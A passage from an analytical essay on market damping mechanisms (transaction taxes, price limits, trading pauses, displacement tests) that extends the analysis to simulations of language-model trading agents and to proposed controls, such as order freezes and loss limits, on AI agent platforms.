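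A current example is Sky, formerly MakerDAO. Harrison (2026) reported on November 19, in *Sky founder's debt leaves $160M stUSDS deposits trapped*, that lenders with $160 million of deposits in Sky's stUSDS market could not withdraw because liquidations were off and borrowers had taken all the available money. The borrowing rate had risen automatically from 5 to 25 per cent within a month to encourage repayment. Yet in ten days borrowers had repaid only about $420,000 of the $162 million they owed.

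Lehar and Parlour describe a rising interest rate as a protection against runs, because borrowers either repay or see their debt grow until bots liquidate them. Sky's market had lost the liquidation step. Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, reportedly owed about half the money, so Harrison thought token holders were unlikely to step in. Christensen called worries about Sky overblown, and two former delegates in decentralised finance saw little danger beyond this market.

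According to *USDS stakers drain Sky liquidity pool in 24 seconds* (Wise, 2026), Christensen repaid $3 million on November 23, and other users withdrew it within 24 seconds. Bots have an advantage in a race to withdraw. Dividing each repayment among all waiting lenders would remove that advantage.

A company that runs an exchange can do more to halt a cascade than a decentralised protocol can. When hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, the exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals and worked with its partners to freeze about $3 billion (Sabin, 2026, *Binance halts trading after biggest-ever crypto hack*). It also promised to cover customers' losses. Some decentralised exchanges keep part of this power. Hyperliquid lets users deposit and withdraw freely but leaves prices and solvency to a smaller group, and Chitra argues that its emergency responses to earlier attacks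 would have been nearly impossible without such a group. Users of both exchanges have to trust the people in control, which decentralised finance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Agreeing the rule in advance

When a system has no operator, its participants have to agree on the damping rule before a crisis and have code carry it out, because a vote during one is too slow. MakerDAO's token holders changed the settings quickly by their own standards, but the auctions had already failed.

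Besides setting the threshold, the rule should keep open the actions that reduce risk, so borrowers can always repay or add collateral during a pause. It should end the pause automatically after a fixed time unless a wider vote extends it, which limits what a few key holders can do. It also has to give borrowers a short period after the restart before bots may liquidate them, and state who bears a shortfall. MakerDAO's rule did the latter for the protocol's own missing Dai, but not for the collateral that borrowers lost.

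A smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so a halt that waits for a separate signal could get stuck in the same congestion as MakerDAO's bids. It is safer to build the check into every withdrawal and liquidation, so that it runs whenever someone tries to take money out, however busy the network is. *ERC-7746* (Pechersky, 2024) proposes a standard way to do this, with safety checks before and after each call to a contract.

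## Checking whether risk fell or only moved

An operator's own records will usually improve after it installs a damping mechanism. A share's price can't fall on an exchange that has halted trading in it, and a tax on trades reduces the number of trades. These improvements don't show that anyone is safer, because the selling may have moved somewhere the records don't cover. The displacement test compares the fall in risk where the mechanism applies with any rise in risk at another venue, at a later time, among other parties or in another form.

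| Where the risk may have gone | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Another venue | Trading, volatility and depth wherever else the same or similar assets trade | Assets under the same rule whose owners can't easily trade elsewhere |
| A later time | Total price movement over the following days, and whether the price carries on or turns back | Assets that came close to the threshold without reaching it |
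| Another party | Each group's gains and losses, measured against a fair value worked out afterwards | The same kind of participant in assets the mechanism did not interrupt |
| Another form | Gaps between linked prices, unfilled orders, trading in substitutes | Similar products with no link to the interrupted assets, and the same product on ordinary days |

### Trading that left Stockholm

Sweden began taxing share trades in January 1984, at 0.5 per cent on the purchase and 0.5 per cent on the sale, and doubled both rates in July 1986. The tax is useful to study because its supporters were reacting to how much young traders earned rather than to unstable prices, so it did not follow a burst of volatility that would have faded anyway.

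Umlauf (1993) examined Swedish share returns from 1980 to 1987 in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*. Share prices and turnover fell after the transaction tax began, but volatility did not. Once the combined rate reached 2 per cent, much of the trading moved to London.

Sweden's transaction tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so foreign investors could avoid it by using a broker elsewhere. Campbell and Froot (1994) report in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* that Stockholm's share of trading in large Swedish companies averaged 61 per cent in 1988 and 52 per cent in 1991, then recovered to 56 per cent in 1992, after Sweden had abolished the tax. They had no figures from before 1988, so they could not show how much trading left when the tax began or when it doubled.

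Shares open only to Swedish owners provide a comparison, because those owners had to set up a foreign company and pay a further tax before they could trade abroad. After the repeal, the proportion of trading done in Stockholm rose by ten percentage points for shares foreigners could own, but by only four points for all shares together.

American institutions paid an average tax of 1.36 per cent on a purchase and sale of Swedish shares in 1987 and only 0.26 per cent in 1990, although the official rate was still 2 per cent. They traded these shares about as much as before. Swedish investors more often responded by trading less, so the tax moved some trades and prevented others. According to Umlauf's evidence, neither response reduced price volatility.

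Sweden extended the tax to bonds in 1989, at 0.03 per cent for those with more than five years to maturity. In the first week, bond trading was about 85 per cent below its average for summer 1987, and trading in interest-rate futures was down about 98 per cent. Little of this business went abroad. Traders switched instead to untaxed Swedish contracts with similar payouts. The government had expected 1,500 million kronor a year from this part of the tax but collected about 50 million.

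### Volatility that may have waited a day

The Tokyo Stock Exchange limits how far a share's price can move in a day. The limits are set in yen and come to between 10 and 20 per cent for shares priced from ¥500 to ¥5,000. Trading continues within the limit, but the price can't fall past it until the next day.

If an exchange limits daily price moves to 10 per cent and news makes a share worth 14 per cent less, the share falls 10 points today and 4 tomorrow. The limit has only postponed part of the fall. But if the news justified a fall of only 8 points, panic might have pushed the price down 14 before it recovered 6. With the limit, the price falls 10 and recovers 2, which cuts the total movement from 20 points to 12. A designer can tell the two cases apart by checking whether prices keep moving in the same direction after hitting the limit or reverse.

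In *Price Limit Performance*, Kim and Rhee (1997) tested critics' claims that price limits push volatility into later days, delay prices from reaching their proper level and interfere with trading. They compared shares that hit the limit with shares that nearly did, because both groups had an extreme day but the limit stopped only the first. *Price Limits Are Not Always Bad* (Ding, 2006) reports that their data, from 1989 to 1992, supported all three criticisms.

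Ding's master's thesis covers 8,390 hits on the upper limit and 3,355 on the lower between 1996 and 2005. Volatility carried over after these hits, but it also carried over in shares that had moved at least 90 per cent of the way to the limit without reaching it, so the limits may not have been the cause. Prices continued in the same direction more often after a hit, especially on the upper limit, which supports the criticism that limits delay price changes.

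Order imbalance, measured as the share of trading that came from the dominant side, eased less on average in shares that hit a limit than in shares that nearly hit one. After a hit on the upper limit, it eased by about 14 per cent, compared with 19 per cent after a near hit. For the lower limit, the figures were 19 and 23 per cent. These averages give little support to Ding's further claim that the limits eased the imbalance.

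*Volatility and Daily Price Limits* applied a stricter comparison to Tokyo data from 2001 to 2005. It used propensity-score matching, which pairs shares with similar estimated chances of hitting the limit, and found no carry-over of volatility after shares hit the lower limit.

Even with matching, this design can't fully separate the effect of a limit from the effect of a larger shock. A share that stopped just short of the limit moved as far as traders wanted, but one that hit it might have fallen twice as far without the limit. Larger shocks tend to be followed by more volatility whether or not there is a limit. I think the Tokyo data provide fair evidence that limits delay price changes, but only weak evidence that they add volatility.

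### Fund prices on August 24, 2015

American shares opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, after steep falls abroad. The price bands introduced after the flash crash triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). Of these pauses, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds.

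A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers buy the fund when it trades below that value and sell the shares it holds. That morning they often lacked a current price for those shares. Trading in some had paused, and by 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies.

If a fund is split equally by value among ten shares, and four with no current price might each reopen 15 per cent lower, the fund could be worth 6 per cent less than it appears. A market maker can't sell those four shares to protect itself, so it bids at least 6 per cent below the apparent value or doesn't bid at all. Meanwhile, many small investors were selling at any price, often because a stop-loss order had triggered.

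About 20 per cent of exchange-traded products fell more than 20 per cent at some point that day, compared with about 6 per cent of company shares. A fund that holds many shares should fall less than its worst holdings, so the prices of many funds no longer matched the value of what they owned.

The bands then slowed the recovery. For the most traded funds, they allowed moves of 10 per cent until 9:45 and 5 per cent afterwards. A fund could drop from $100 to $81 in two 10 per cent steps before 9:45, but four 5 per cent steps up afterwards would take it only to $98.46. If trading paused at each step, the recovery would include at least 20 minutes of pauses. More than 60 per cent of the day's pauses stopped a rising price, and 88 per cent of those came after 9:45.

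The late openings also prevented the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. It halts trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, but the official index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its home exchange. According to the SEC staff's research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent when current prices implied a fall of about 8 per cent.

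Stress had moved from falling shares to mispriced funds, and some of it had moved to different investors. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a fund at $75 when its holdings were worth $95 lost $20 a share to the buyer. Volatility figures don't show that transfer. To measure it, an investigator would need records of who traded, and would compare small investors in these funds with small investors in funds that held bonds or foreign shares.

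*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) uses only public data, which did not identify the traders. It compares each fund's activity that morning with the four previous Mondays. Funds were more likely to pause if trading had surged or their order books had thinned. The quarter of funds that normally followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely.

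This fits the explanation based on missing prices, but investors rushing to get out of American shares would have sold the same funds. Missing prices also don't easily explain the gap in QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. All the shares it holds opened at 9:30, yet the fund traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. Pauses and late openings probably widened the gaps, but heavy selling into thin order books would have caused some gap even without them.

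### The repairs

ICI, the fund industry's association, said the pauses themselves had worked and blamed exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening. Several changes followed:

- If a security doesn't trade in its opening auction, the bands now start from the previous day's close, as SEC (2016) announced. They had started from the midpoint of the opening quotes, which could be far from a realistic price.
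- Under the order in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), a pause lasts until the listing exchange reopens the security, unless that exchange has a technical fault. Trading can't restart without price bands.
- The listing exchange can extend a pause if it can't find a balanced price within set limits, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*.
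- By 2025 the bands were no longer twice as wide at the opening.

The NYSE also stopped accepting stop-loss orders. Brokers can still hold these orders themselves and send an ordinary market order when the price falls far enough, so this change may have moved some of the selling without reducing it.

Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75 per cent after the change to the opening price. The drop was largest in less-traded securities and in the first half hour, where the change should have mattered most, so the change probably removed many needless pauses. But the lower count doesn't show whether investors are safer, because a rule that makes pauses rarer would lower it either way.

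The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) reports 10,763 trading pauses, up 22.5 per cent on 2024. The committee, which represents the exchanges, saw no need to adjust the price bands, but it compared the two years without a control group. Quotes for most types of security were 17 to 22 per cent more volatile in 2025, which could account for much of the rise in pauses.

Risk can also move to hours the bands don't cover. The bands apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but exchanges are preparing for overnight trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the exchanges' proposal for bands of 20 per cent from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges concede that these overnight bands could keep some prices from adjusting to news.

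### Correcting a before-and-after comparison

Operators tend to install damping mechanisms after turbulent periods, which end on their own. In this made-up example, an exchange introduces trading pauses on June 1, after a volatile May, and counts the large one-minute price jumps each day.

| Group | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with the new pauses | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Similar shares on an unconnected exchange | 48 | 24 | −24 |
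| Funds that hold the shares with pauses | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Similar funds that hold other shares | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The exchange announces that pauses have cut jumps by 60 per cent. But jumps halved on the unconnected exchange too, as the turbulence passed. A difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change under the rule:

(20 − 50) − (24 − 48) = −6

The pauses therefore prevented about six jumps a day, not 30. The same calculation for the funds gives

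(16 − 20) − (10 − 20) = +6

The number of jumps in the linked funds also fell, but by six less than it would have without the pauses. If a jump in a fund does as much harm as a jump in a share, the pauses only moved the risk from shares to funds.

If the exchange had used the linked funds as its comparison group, it would have credited the pauses with preventing 26 jumps. Some of the risk had moved to the funds, which made the shares look better by comparison. A good comparison group is similar to the group under the rule but trades little with it. The method also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The designer can check this by testing whether the two groups moved together in earlier months.

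A regulator can create a comparison group by applying a rule to only some assets. The SEC did this when it tested larger minimum price steps on samples of smaller companies' shares and kept others as controls. In *Rethinking Decimalization*, Blau and Whitby (2018) compared changes in trading activity between the two groups, using a difference-in-differences method, and found no meaningful effect. The price bands also began as a pilot, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), but the plan was meant to cover the whole stock market, which left no lasting control group.

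### What each side would have to concede

People who think damping mostly relocates stress point out that a halt doesn't change the news or anyone's debts. A fund that must raise $10 million by Friday will sell whatever is still trading. Sifat and Mohamad cite the related argument that a halt makes investors keep risks they would rather pass to someone more willing to bear them. Sweden's tax supports this view, as does route flap damping, which cut off networks whose links had failed only once.

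Anyone who claims that a particular damping mechanism only moved risk should drop that claim if risk falls relative to a sound comparison group and no matching rise appears in linked venues, on later days, among other parties or in substitutes. They can't reply that the risk must have gone somewhere nobody looked, because then no evidence could count against the claim.

Supporters of damping answer that in a feedback loop most of the selling is a response to earlier selling. If a mechanism stops the early sales, the later ones never happen, so they can't move elsewhere. For example, lowering the gain from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the total fall after a 1 per cent shock from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, without shifting the other three points to another market. A pause can also help, because buyers hold back when they can't tell what price they will get, and a pause lets them see the orders first. Coordinating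 halts across trading venues keeps selling from moving between them, as in the American halts of March 2020.

Some of the better evidence on damping mechanisms comes from Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges, which began extending the closing auction whenever the price was about to jump. In *Do volatility extensions improve the quality of closing call auctions?*, Félez-Viñas and Hagströmer found that the extensions reduced temporary price swings and deterred manipulation.

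Supporters of a halt should concede that it didn't reduce risk if the prices of paused assets usually fall as far, and move as much in total, as those of comparable assets that never paused. They should also concede this if losses fall where the rule applies but rise by as much elsewhere. They can argue that things would have been worse without the halt only if they stated beforehand what would count as worse.

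Sifat and Mohamad judge the research on circuit breakers to be mixed, perhaps leaning slightly against them.

### Why the evidence stays thin

Market-wide halts happen only in crises, when prices would move abnormally even without a halt. Korea's sidecars are triggered much more often, so they offer an unusual chance to study many events under one rule.

A new rule may also replace an old one, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, counted trading pauses and erroneous trades before and after price bands were introduced. The bands replaced an earlier circuit breaker for single shares, so comparing the two periods doesn't show how a market without any halts would behave.

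Nobody can observe the crashes that a mechanism prevented, and crashes are too rare for a simple count to show whether it works. Suppose a market has one crash every five years on average, and a new trading halt cuts that to one every ten. The expected number of crashes over 20 years would fall from four to two. But even if the halt did nothing, there would be a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer. Even if the halt prevented every crash, it would take about 15 years before the chance of seeing none by luck fell to 5 per cent.

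### A procedure for the displacement test

1. Before switching the mechanism on, write down which harm should fall and by how much. List the venues, hours, parties and substitutes that could take the displaced activity, and start collecting data on them.

2. Apply the mechanism to a random half of the assets or agents, or introduce it in stages. Keep anything closely linked to the treated half out of the comparison group.

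3. Choose a measure that the mechanism doesn't change automatically. Gerig and Murphy avoided comparing price moves because pauses cut those moves short. For a halt, the total price movement from an hour before it to several days after is safer than volatility during the halt.

4. Calculate a difference-in-differences for the treated group and for each place on the list, in a common unit such as money lost. Divide the total rise elsewhere by the fall under the mechanism to get the displaced share. When NYMEX told Amaranth to cut its September gas position, for example, the fund's October position grew within two days by 85 per cent of the reduction.

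5. Study near misses as well as full activations, since they are more common and show how participants behave as the threshold approaches.

6. If the mechanism is ever suspended or repealed, measure everything again. Trading in Swedish bonds and futures recovered after the tax ended, which is better evidence that the tax had suppressed it than the original fall alone.

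## Testing damping on language-model trading agents

In a simulated market, researchers can run the same hour with and without a damping mechanism and change nothing else, so they don't need to search for a good comparison group. Wang and Saxena did this with hundreds of agents that used language models to make trading decisions. They had reviewed 15 published designs for such agents, and none described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the model. None of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena used their experiment to estimate the harm these gaps could cause.

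### How three models responded

The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash to manage 300 shares and reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. Each prompt gave recent prices and the position's profit or loss. The prompts covered three companies and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6 to +6 per cent. The agent had either just bought its shares or held shares worth 3 per cent less than it had paid. Half the prompts also included a false, unsourced negative report about the company. That made 108 situations, and each model answered each one three times.

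DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the false report, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. In a smaller test, Luna and DeepSeek responded in much the same way to other bad news and a prompt that stressed protecting capital.

Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 per cent and its position was at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sold in up to a third of cases if its position was at a loss. DeepSeek's selling can therefore feed a downward price spiral, while Luna adds nothing to the gain unless there is news.

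The researchers also tested the agents on four old hoaxes that had moved real markets. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on two of them, usually to wait for confirmation, but it always sold on a third. Gemini seemed to recognise one hoax from its training data, which would not help it with a new one.

### One share for one hour

The simulated market has one stock, worth $100 a share throughout, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Built-in value traders, which know this value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it and sell at the same rate when the price is above it. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004 in a calm market and by up to five times as much after a volatile minute.

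Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, which is about how long a popular open-source design takes to make a decision. The agents start their cycles at different times. To save on model calls, the simulation looks up how often the model bought or sold in similar situations and picks a decision at random with those odds.

One of three shocks begins at minute ten:

- The false report reaches 14 out of 15 agents. Without any agents in the market, it lowers the price by only 0.1 per cent.
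- An ordinary large seller disposes of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6 per cent without agents.
- In the outside crash, a larger seller disposes of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The price falls 9.2 per cent without agents, about as far as in the flash crash of 2010.

The value traders' rule roughly explains the last two figures. The ordinary seller sells 200 shares a second, and value traders buy that many only when the price is $2.50 too low. The larger seller sells 733 a second, and value traders buy that many only when the price is about $9.20 too low.

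By the same calculation, 200 agents selling everything within four minutes should lower the price by about $2.90. But with 200 DeepSeek agents, the false report made the price fall by at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs. The price probably falls further than calculated because large orders arrive close together as liquidity thins. One agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents when the price is calm and by up to 60 cents when it is volatile. When the researchers kept liquidity constant or split each sale into four, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 agents still caused a crash in every run.

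### What each control achieved

The order freeze blocks new orders from agents for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within a minute. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position, but the agent keeps its shares. The loss limit also comes with a cap of 300 shares per agent. The order freeze and the loss limit both run as ordinary code outside the model. The source check lets an agent act on a report only if a second source confirms it.

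The table gives the average deepest fall over 50 runs with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False report | Ordinary large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US price band and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
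| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three of the researchers' controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The outside crash deepens to 17.3 per cent because DeepSeek agents holding shares at a loss join the selling. Their owners end up 6.9 per cent worse off than if the agents had kept the shares. The result depends on the model. The crash reaches 10.8 per cent with Gemini agents and stays at 9.2 per cent with Luna agents. The result is also based on only nine answers for each combination of price change, news and position. When the researchers resampled those answers, the crash with DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent.

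The source check can't help when agents are reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400, the false report still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs.

The loss limit acts late after a false report because agents start selling before they have lost anything. Six per cent of the false-report runs with a loss limit still ended in a crash. The freeze works sooner because the first sharp fall triggers it, and it also blocks orders that are already on their way.

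The freeze outperforms the American pause partly because its threshold is much tighter. It triggers at three times the typical one-minute price change in a calm market, which is 23 cents or less given the simulation's random noise. The American band allows a move of about $5. The freeze also stops only the agents, so value traders can keep buying. Both large sellers finish within ten minutes, the length of the freeze, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if agents return while someone else is still selling heavily.

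### Why the American pause never started

Wang and Saxena ran the false report 300 times with 200 or 400 agents and the American rule in force, and the rule never triggered a pause. Its 5 per cent band is centred on the five-minute average price, which fell along with the market.

Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, so the price is still just inside the band. If the same drop took one minute, the average would have less time to adjust, and the band would stop the fall just under $95.

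The outside crash was fast enough to trigger about two pauses per run, but the agents still deepened it. Comparing the price with the previous day's close would catch a four-minute slide more reliably, although it would also stop more trading after genuine news.

### Why the loss limit should not sell

When the researchers replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss order at the same 3 per cent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The sales cascaded, as they can with human investors' stop-loss orders. If all 400 agents sold their shares in the same second, the price would drop $48 even before liquidity thinned. In the outside crash, all 150 runs collapsed even with the freeze added, because stop-loss sales bypassed it.

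Halting leaves the owner exposed to any further fall, so the researchers also tested true bad news that cut the share's value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

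However, the simulation favours holding, because the value falls only once and value traders always bring the price back to it. If a company kept getting worse, a halted agent could lose far more than one that had sold early. A halt should therefore alert the owner, who can decide whether to sell.

### Faster agents, varied timing and mixed models

Faster decisions made the outside crash worse. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3 per cent when they decided every four minutes, 24.6 per cent at two minutes and 35.9 per cent at one minute. Faster agents sell while the original seller is still active, and their sales lower the price before the next agents decide. With the freeze and loss limit, the fall stayed at about 9.2 per cent even when agents decided every minute, so only the safety code, not the model, needs to be fast.

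With 400 agents, varied timing cut the share of runs in which the false report caused a crash from 100 per cent to 13 per cent. Each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, which gave value traders more time to absorb the sales. The agents still sold the same amount in total, however, and with 600 agents the market crashed in 97 per cent of runs.

Mixing the three models did little to prevent crashes after the false report, because all three sold in response to it. Mixed populations caused a crash in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. In the outside crash, mixing reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent, because a third of the agents behaved like Luna and did not sell in response to falling prices.

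Giving the agents five investor personalities, such as a long-term saver and a day trader, had mixed results. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the false report caused a crash in only 4 per cent of runs, but with 400 it still caused one in every run. Personalities made the market less stable with Luna, as some agents became momentum traders that sold after prices fell. With 400 Luna agents, the ordinary large sale caused a crash in every run, but it never did when they had a single prompt.

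*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* also found little benefit from using different model providers. It simulates AI wealth advisers trading 20 shares daily, using formulas instead of live model calls. Varying the advisers' risk settings, spreading trades over several days and adding a circuit breaker on their participation together cut extreme selling by 63 per cent. Spreading clients across providers changed it by only 0.2 per cent. The advisers' opinions mostly led them to move money between shares, while their automatic risk rules made them sell all shares at once. This suggests checking how agents reduce risk before considering which company supplied the model.

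### False halts in calm hours

The freeze's threshold is tight enough that it sometimes triggers when nothing is wrong, because two or three agents selling close together can lower the price by more than 23 cents. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off 0.6 freezes on average, which would block their orders for about six minutes. Gemini agents trade more because they buy after falls, and 400 of them set off 2.4 freezes, or about 24 minutes.

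Raising the threshold from three to five times the typical move cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 freezes an hour. Together with the loss limit, the looser freeze still kept each shock within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

The position cap also had the drawback of blocking purchases, because it equalled each agent's starting holding. With the freeze and loss limit, the Gemini agents' hourly trading fell from 9.8 to 4.1 per cent of their holdings. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored their trading and changed the depth of the falls under the loss limit by at most 0.1 percentage points.

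### How far the results apply

The value traders never run out of money or leave, whereas real buyers often withdraw in a crash. When the researchers halved these traders' buying, the outside crash reached 18.4 per cent without agents and 31.6 per cent with 400 agents. The controls still removed nearly all of the agents' contribution to the crash, but they couldn't make up for the reduced buying.

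The number of agents needed for a crash depends on liquidity. The simulated share is thinly traded, and a $12 million sale over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6 per cent. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents for the false report to cause a crash in every run. That is about one per cent of the AI trading accounts that the retail broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those 1,500 would all have to trade the same share and make decisions as if they ran on one model.

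The agents are also simpler than many real designs, which combine several roles and keep a memory of past trades. The four-minute delay comes from a popular open-source design that now uses a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, by default. The experiment did not measure how that model responds.

In a small check on the lookup tables, Luna made 10,003 live decisions after the false report. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, matching the earlier results. But Luna doesn't sell on falling prices alone, so this check is not evidence about the DeepSeek agents that deepened the outside crash. The experiment also can't show whether a freeze would push selling elsewhere, because it has only one share and one market.

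### Bubbles among AI traders

Prompts can also act as a damping mechanism. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created markets in which every trader was a language-model agent. They used 14 models, and each market had either 20 agents running the same model or 24 split equally between two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds after some practice.

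Cash earned 5 per cent a round, and each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 units with equal probability. The average payment of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout. A price well above that was a bubble.

The agents tended to expect recent price changes to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. In their written reasoning during bubbles, they mentioned chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Prompts that discouraged such habits made the bubbles significantly smaller, while prompts that encouraged them made the bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use prompts as "cognitive guardrails".

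This could reduce the gain before a crisis, but an owner can rewrite a prompt and a model may not follow it, so the system would still need limits in ordinary code. The two experiments also found different responses to losses. Ouyang and Sui's agents tended to keep losing shares and sell winners, whereas DeepSeek in the other experiment was most likely to sell when it was losing money. A designer should test the actual model and prompt under falling prices rather than assume that either result applies.

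Agents that follow prices may also attract manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research showing how informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who trade in the direction of recent price moves.

### What central banks are testing

The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that it was using simulations to study AI risks, including herding among trading agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank was responding to the committee's accusation that it had taken a "wait-and-see" approach.

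In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers that use language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. The comparison could separate the effects of language models from those of automation in general. Its aims include finding out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour. BIS plans a proof-of-concept report, but the announcement gave no results.

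Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that the work could explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly. By November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

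## Installing damping on AI agent platforms and protocols

The order freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation depended on an exchange that received every order and could refuse any of them. Few places where AI agents shop, book travel, negotiate or use one another's tools have an equivalent. A designer has to use substitutes, none of which does everything an exchange does.

### What exchanges have and agent platforms lack

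| What an exchange has | What could stand in for it | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| One price to watch | Transaction counts, spending, queue length | The difference between a busy day and a runaway loop, if the operator watches only one of them |
| Registered participants | Agent identifiers tied to a legal owner | Agents whose owners never registered them |
| A single point through which orders pass | Payment networks, model providers | Actions that cost nothing, and models that owners run themselves |
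| Legal power to halt | Terms of service, contracts between platforms | Anyone who hasn't signed |
| Agreed rules for restarting | Gradual release of waiting requests | Platforms that reopen on their own schedule |

Suppose an online marketplace normally handles 10,000 transactions an hour, worth $400,000. During a sale, it handles 30,000, worth $1.2 million. If agents get stuck placing and cancelling orders, it may also handle 30,000, but completed sales stay at $400,000. Sales per transaction are $40 during the sale and about $13 in the loop, so an operator needs to track at least transaction count and completed sales to tell the two apart. Even these measures would miss a loop like the one between the two booksellers, where prices rose and nobody bought anything.

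Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Each person had an average of 88 agents, so a limit per agent would restrain almost nobody. Technical standards for agent identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Withdrawing a credential is also hard, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Some systems avoid this problem with credentials that expire quickly. An issuer that renewed them every ten minutes could stop an agent within ten minutes by refusing to renew. But after a halt, it would have to renew thousands at once, which is how AWS's server leases got stuck in October 2025.

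Where agents spend money, payment networks are probably the best substitute for a single point at which to install damping. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent made a purchase. A network with that information could slow agents' purchases without interrupting people's own card payments. It would not see messages, free bookings or calls to free tools. A model provider sees all the requests its customers' agents make, but often can't tell what those requests lead to.

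**The power to halt and restart.** The London Metal Exchange had to defend its cancellation of nickel trades in court, even though its members had accepted its rulebook. A platform that stopped other companies' agents would be in a weaker legal position. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no standards body has brought operators together to plan halts across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption.

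These gaps matter less when fewer organisations are involved. A company that runs all the agents in a system can stop and restart them as it likes, but it mainly lacks a good signal for when to do so. Several companies that share a platform can fill most of the gaps by contract. On the open internet, nobody can make the agents' owners agree to such terms.

### Three proposals compared

| | Tomašev and colleagues | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Inverso and colleagues |
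|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A closed market with controlled links to the outside | Mainly platforms that several organisations share | The rules by which a market orders and matches requests |
| What starts it | Unusual activity or concentration of resources | Delays always apply; breakers respond to agents acting alike | Always in force |
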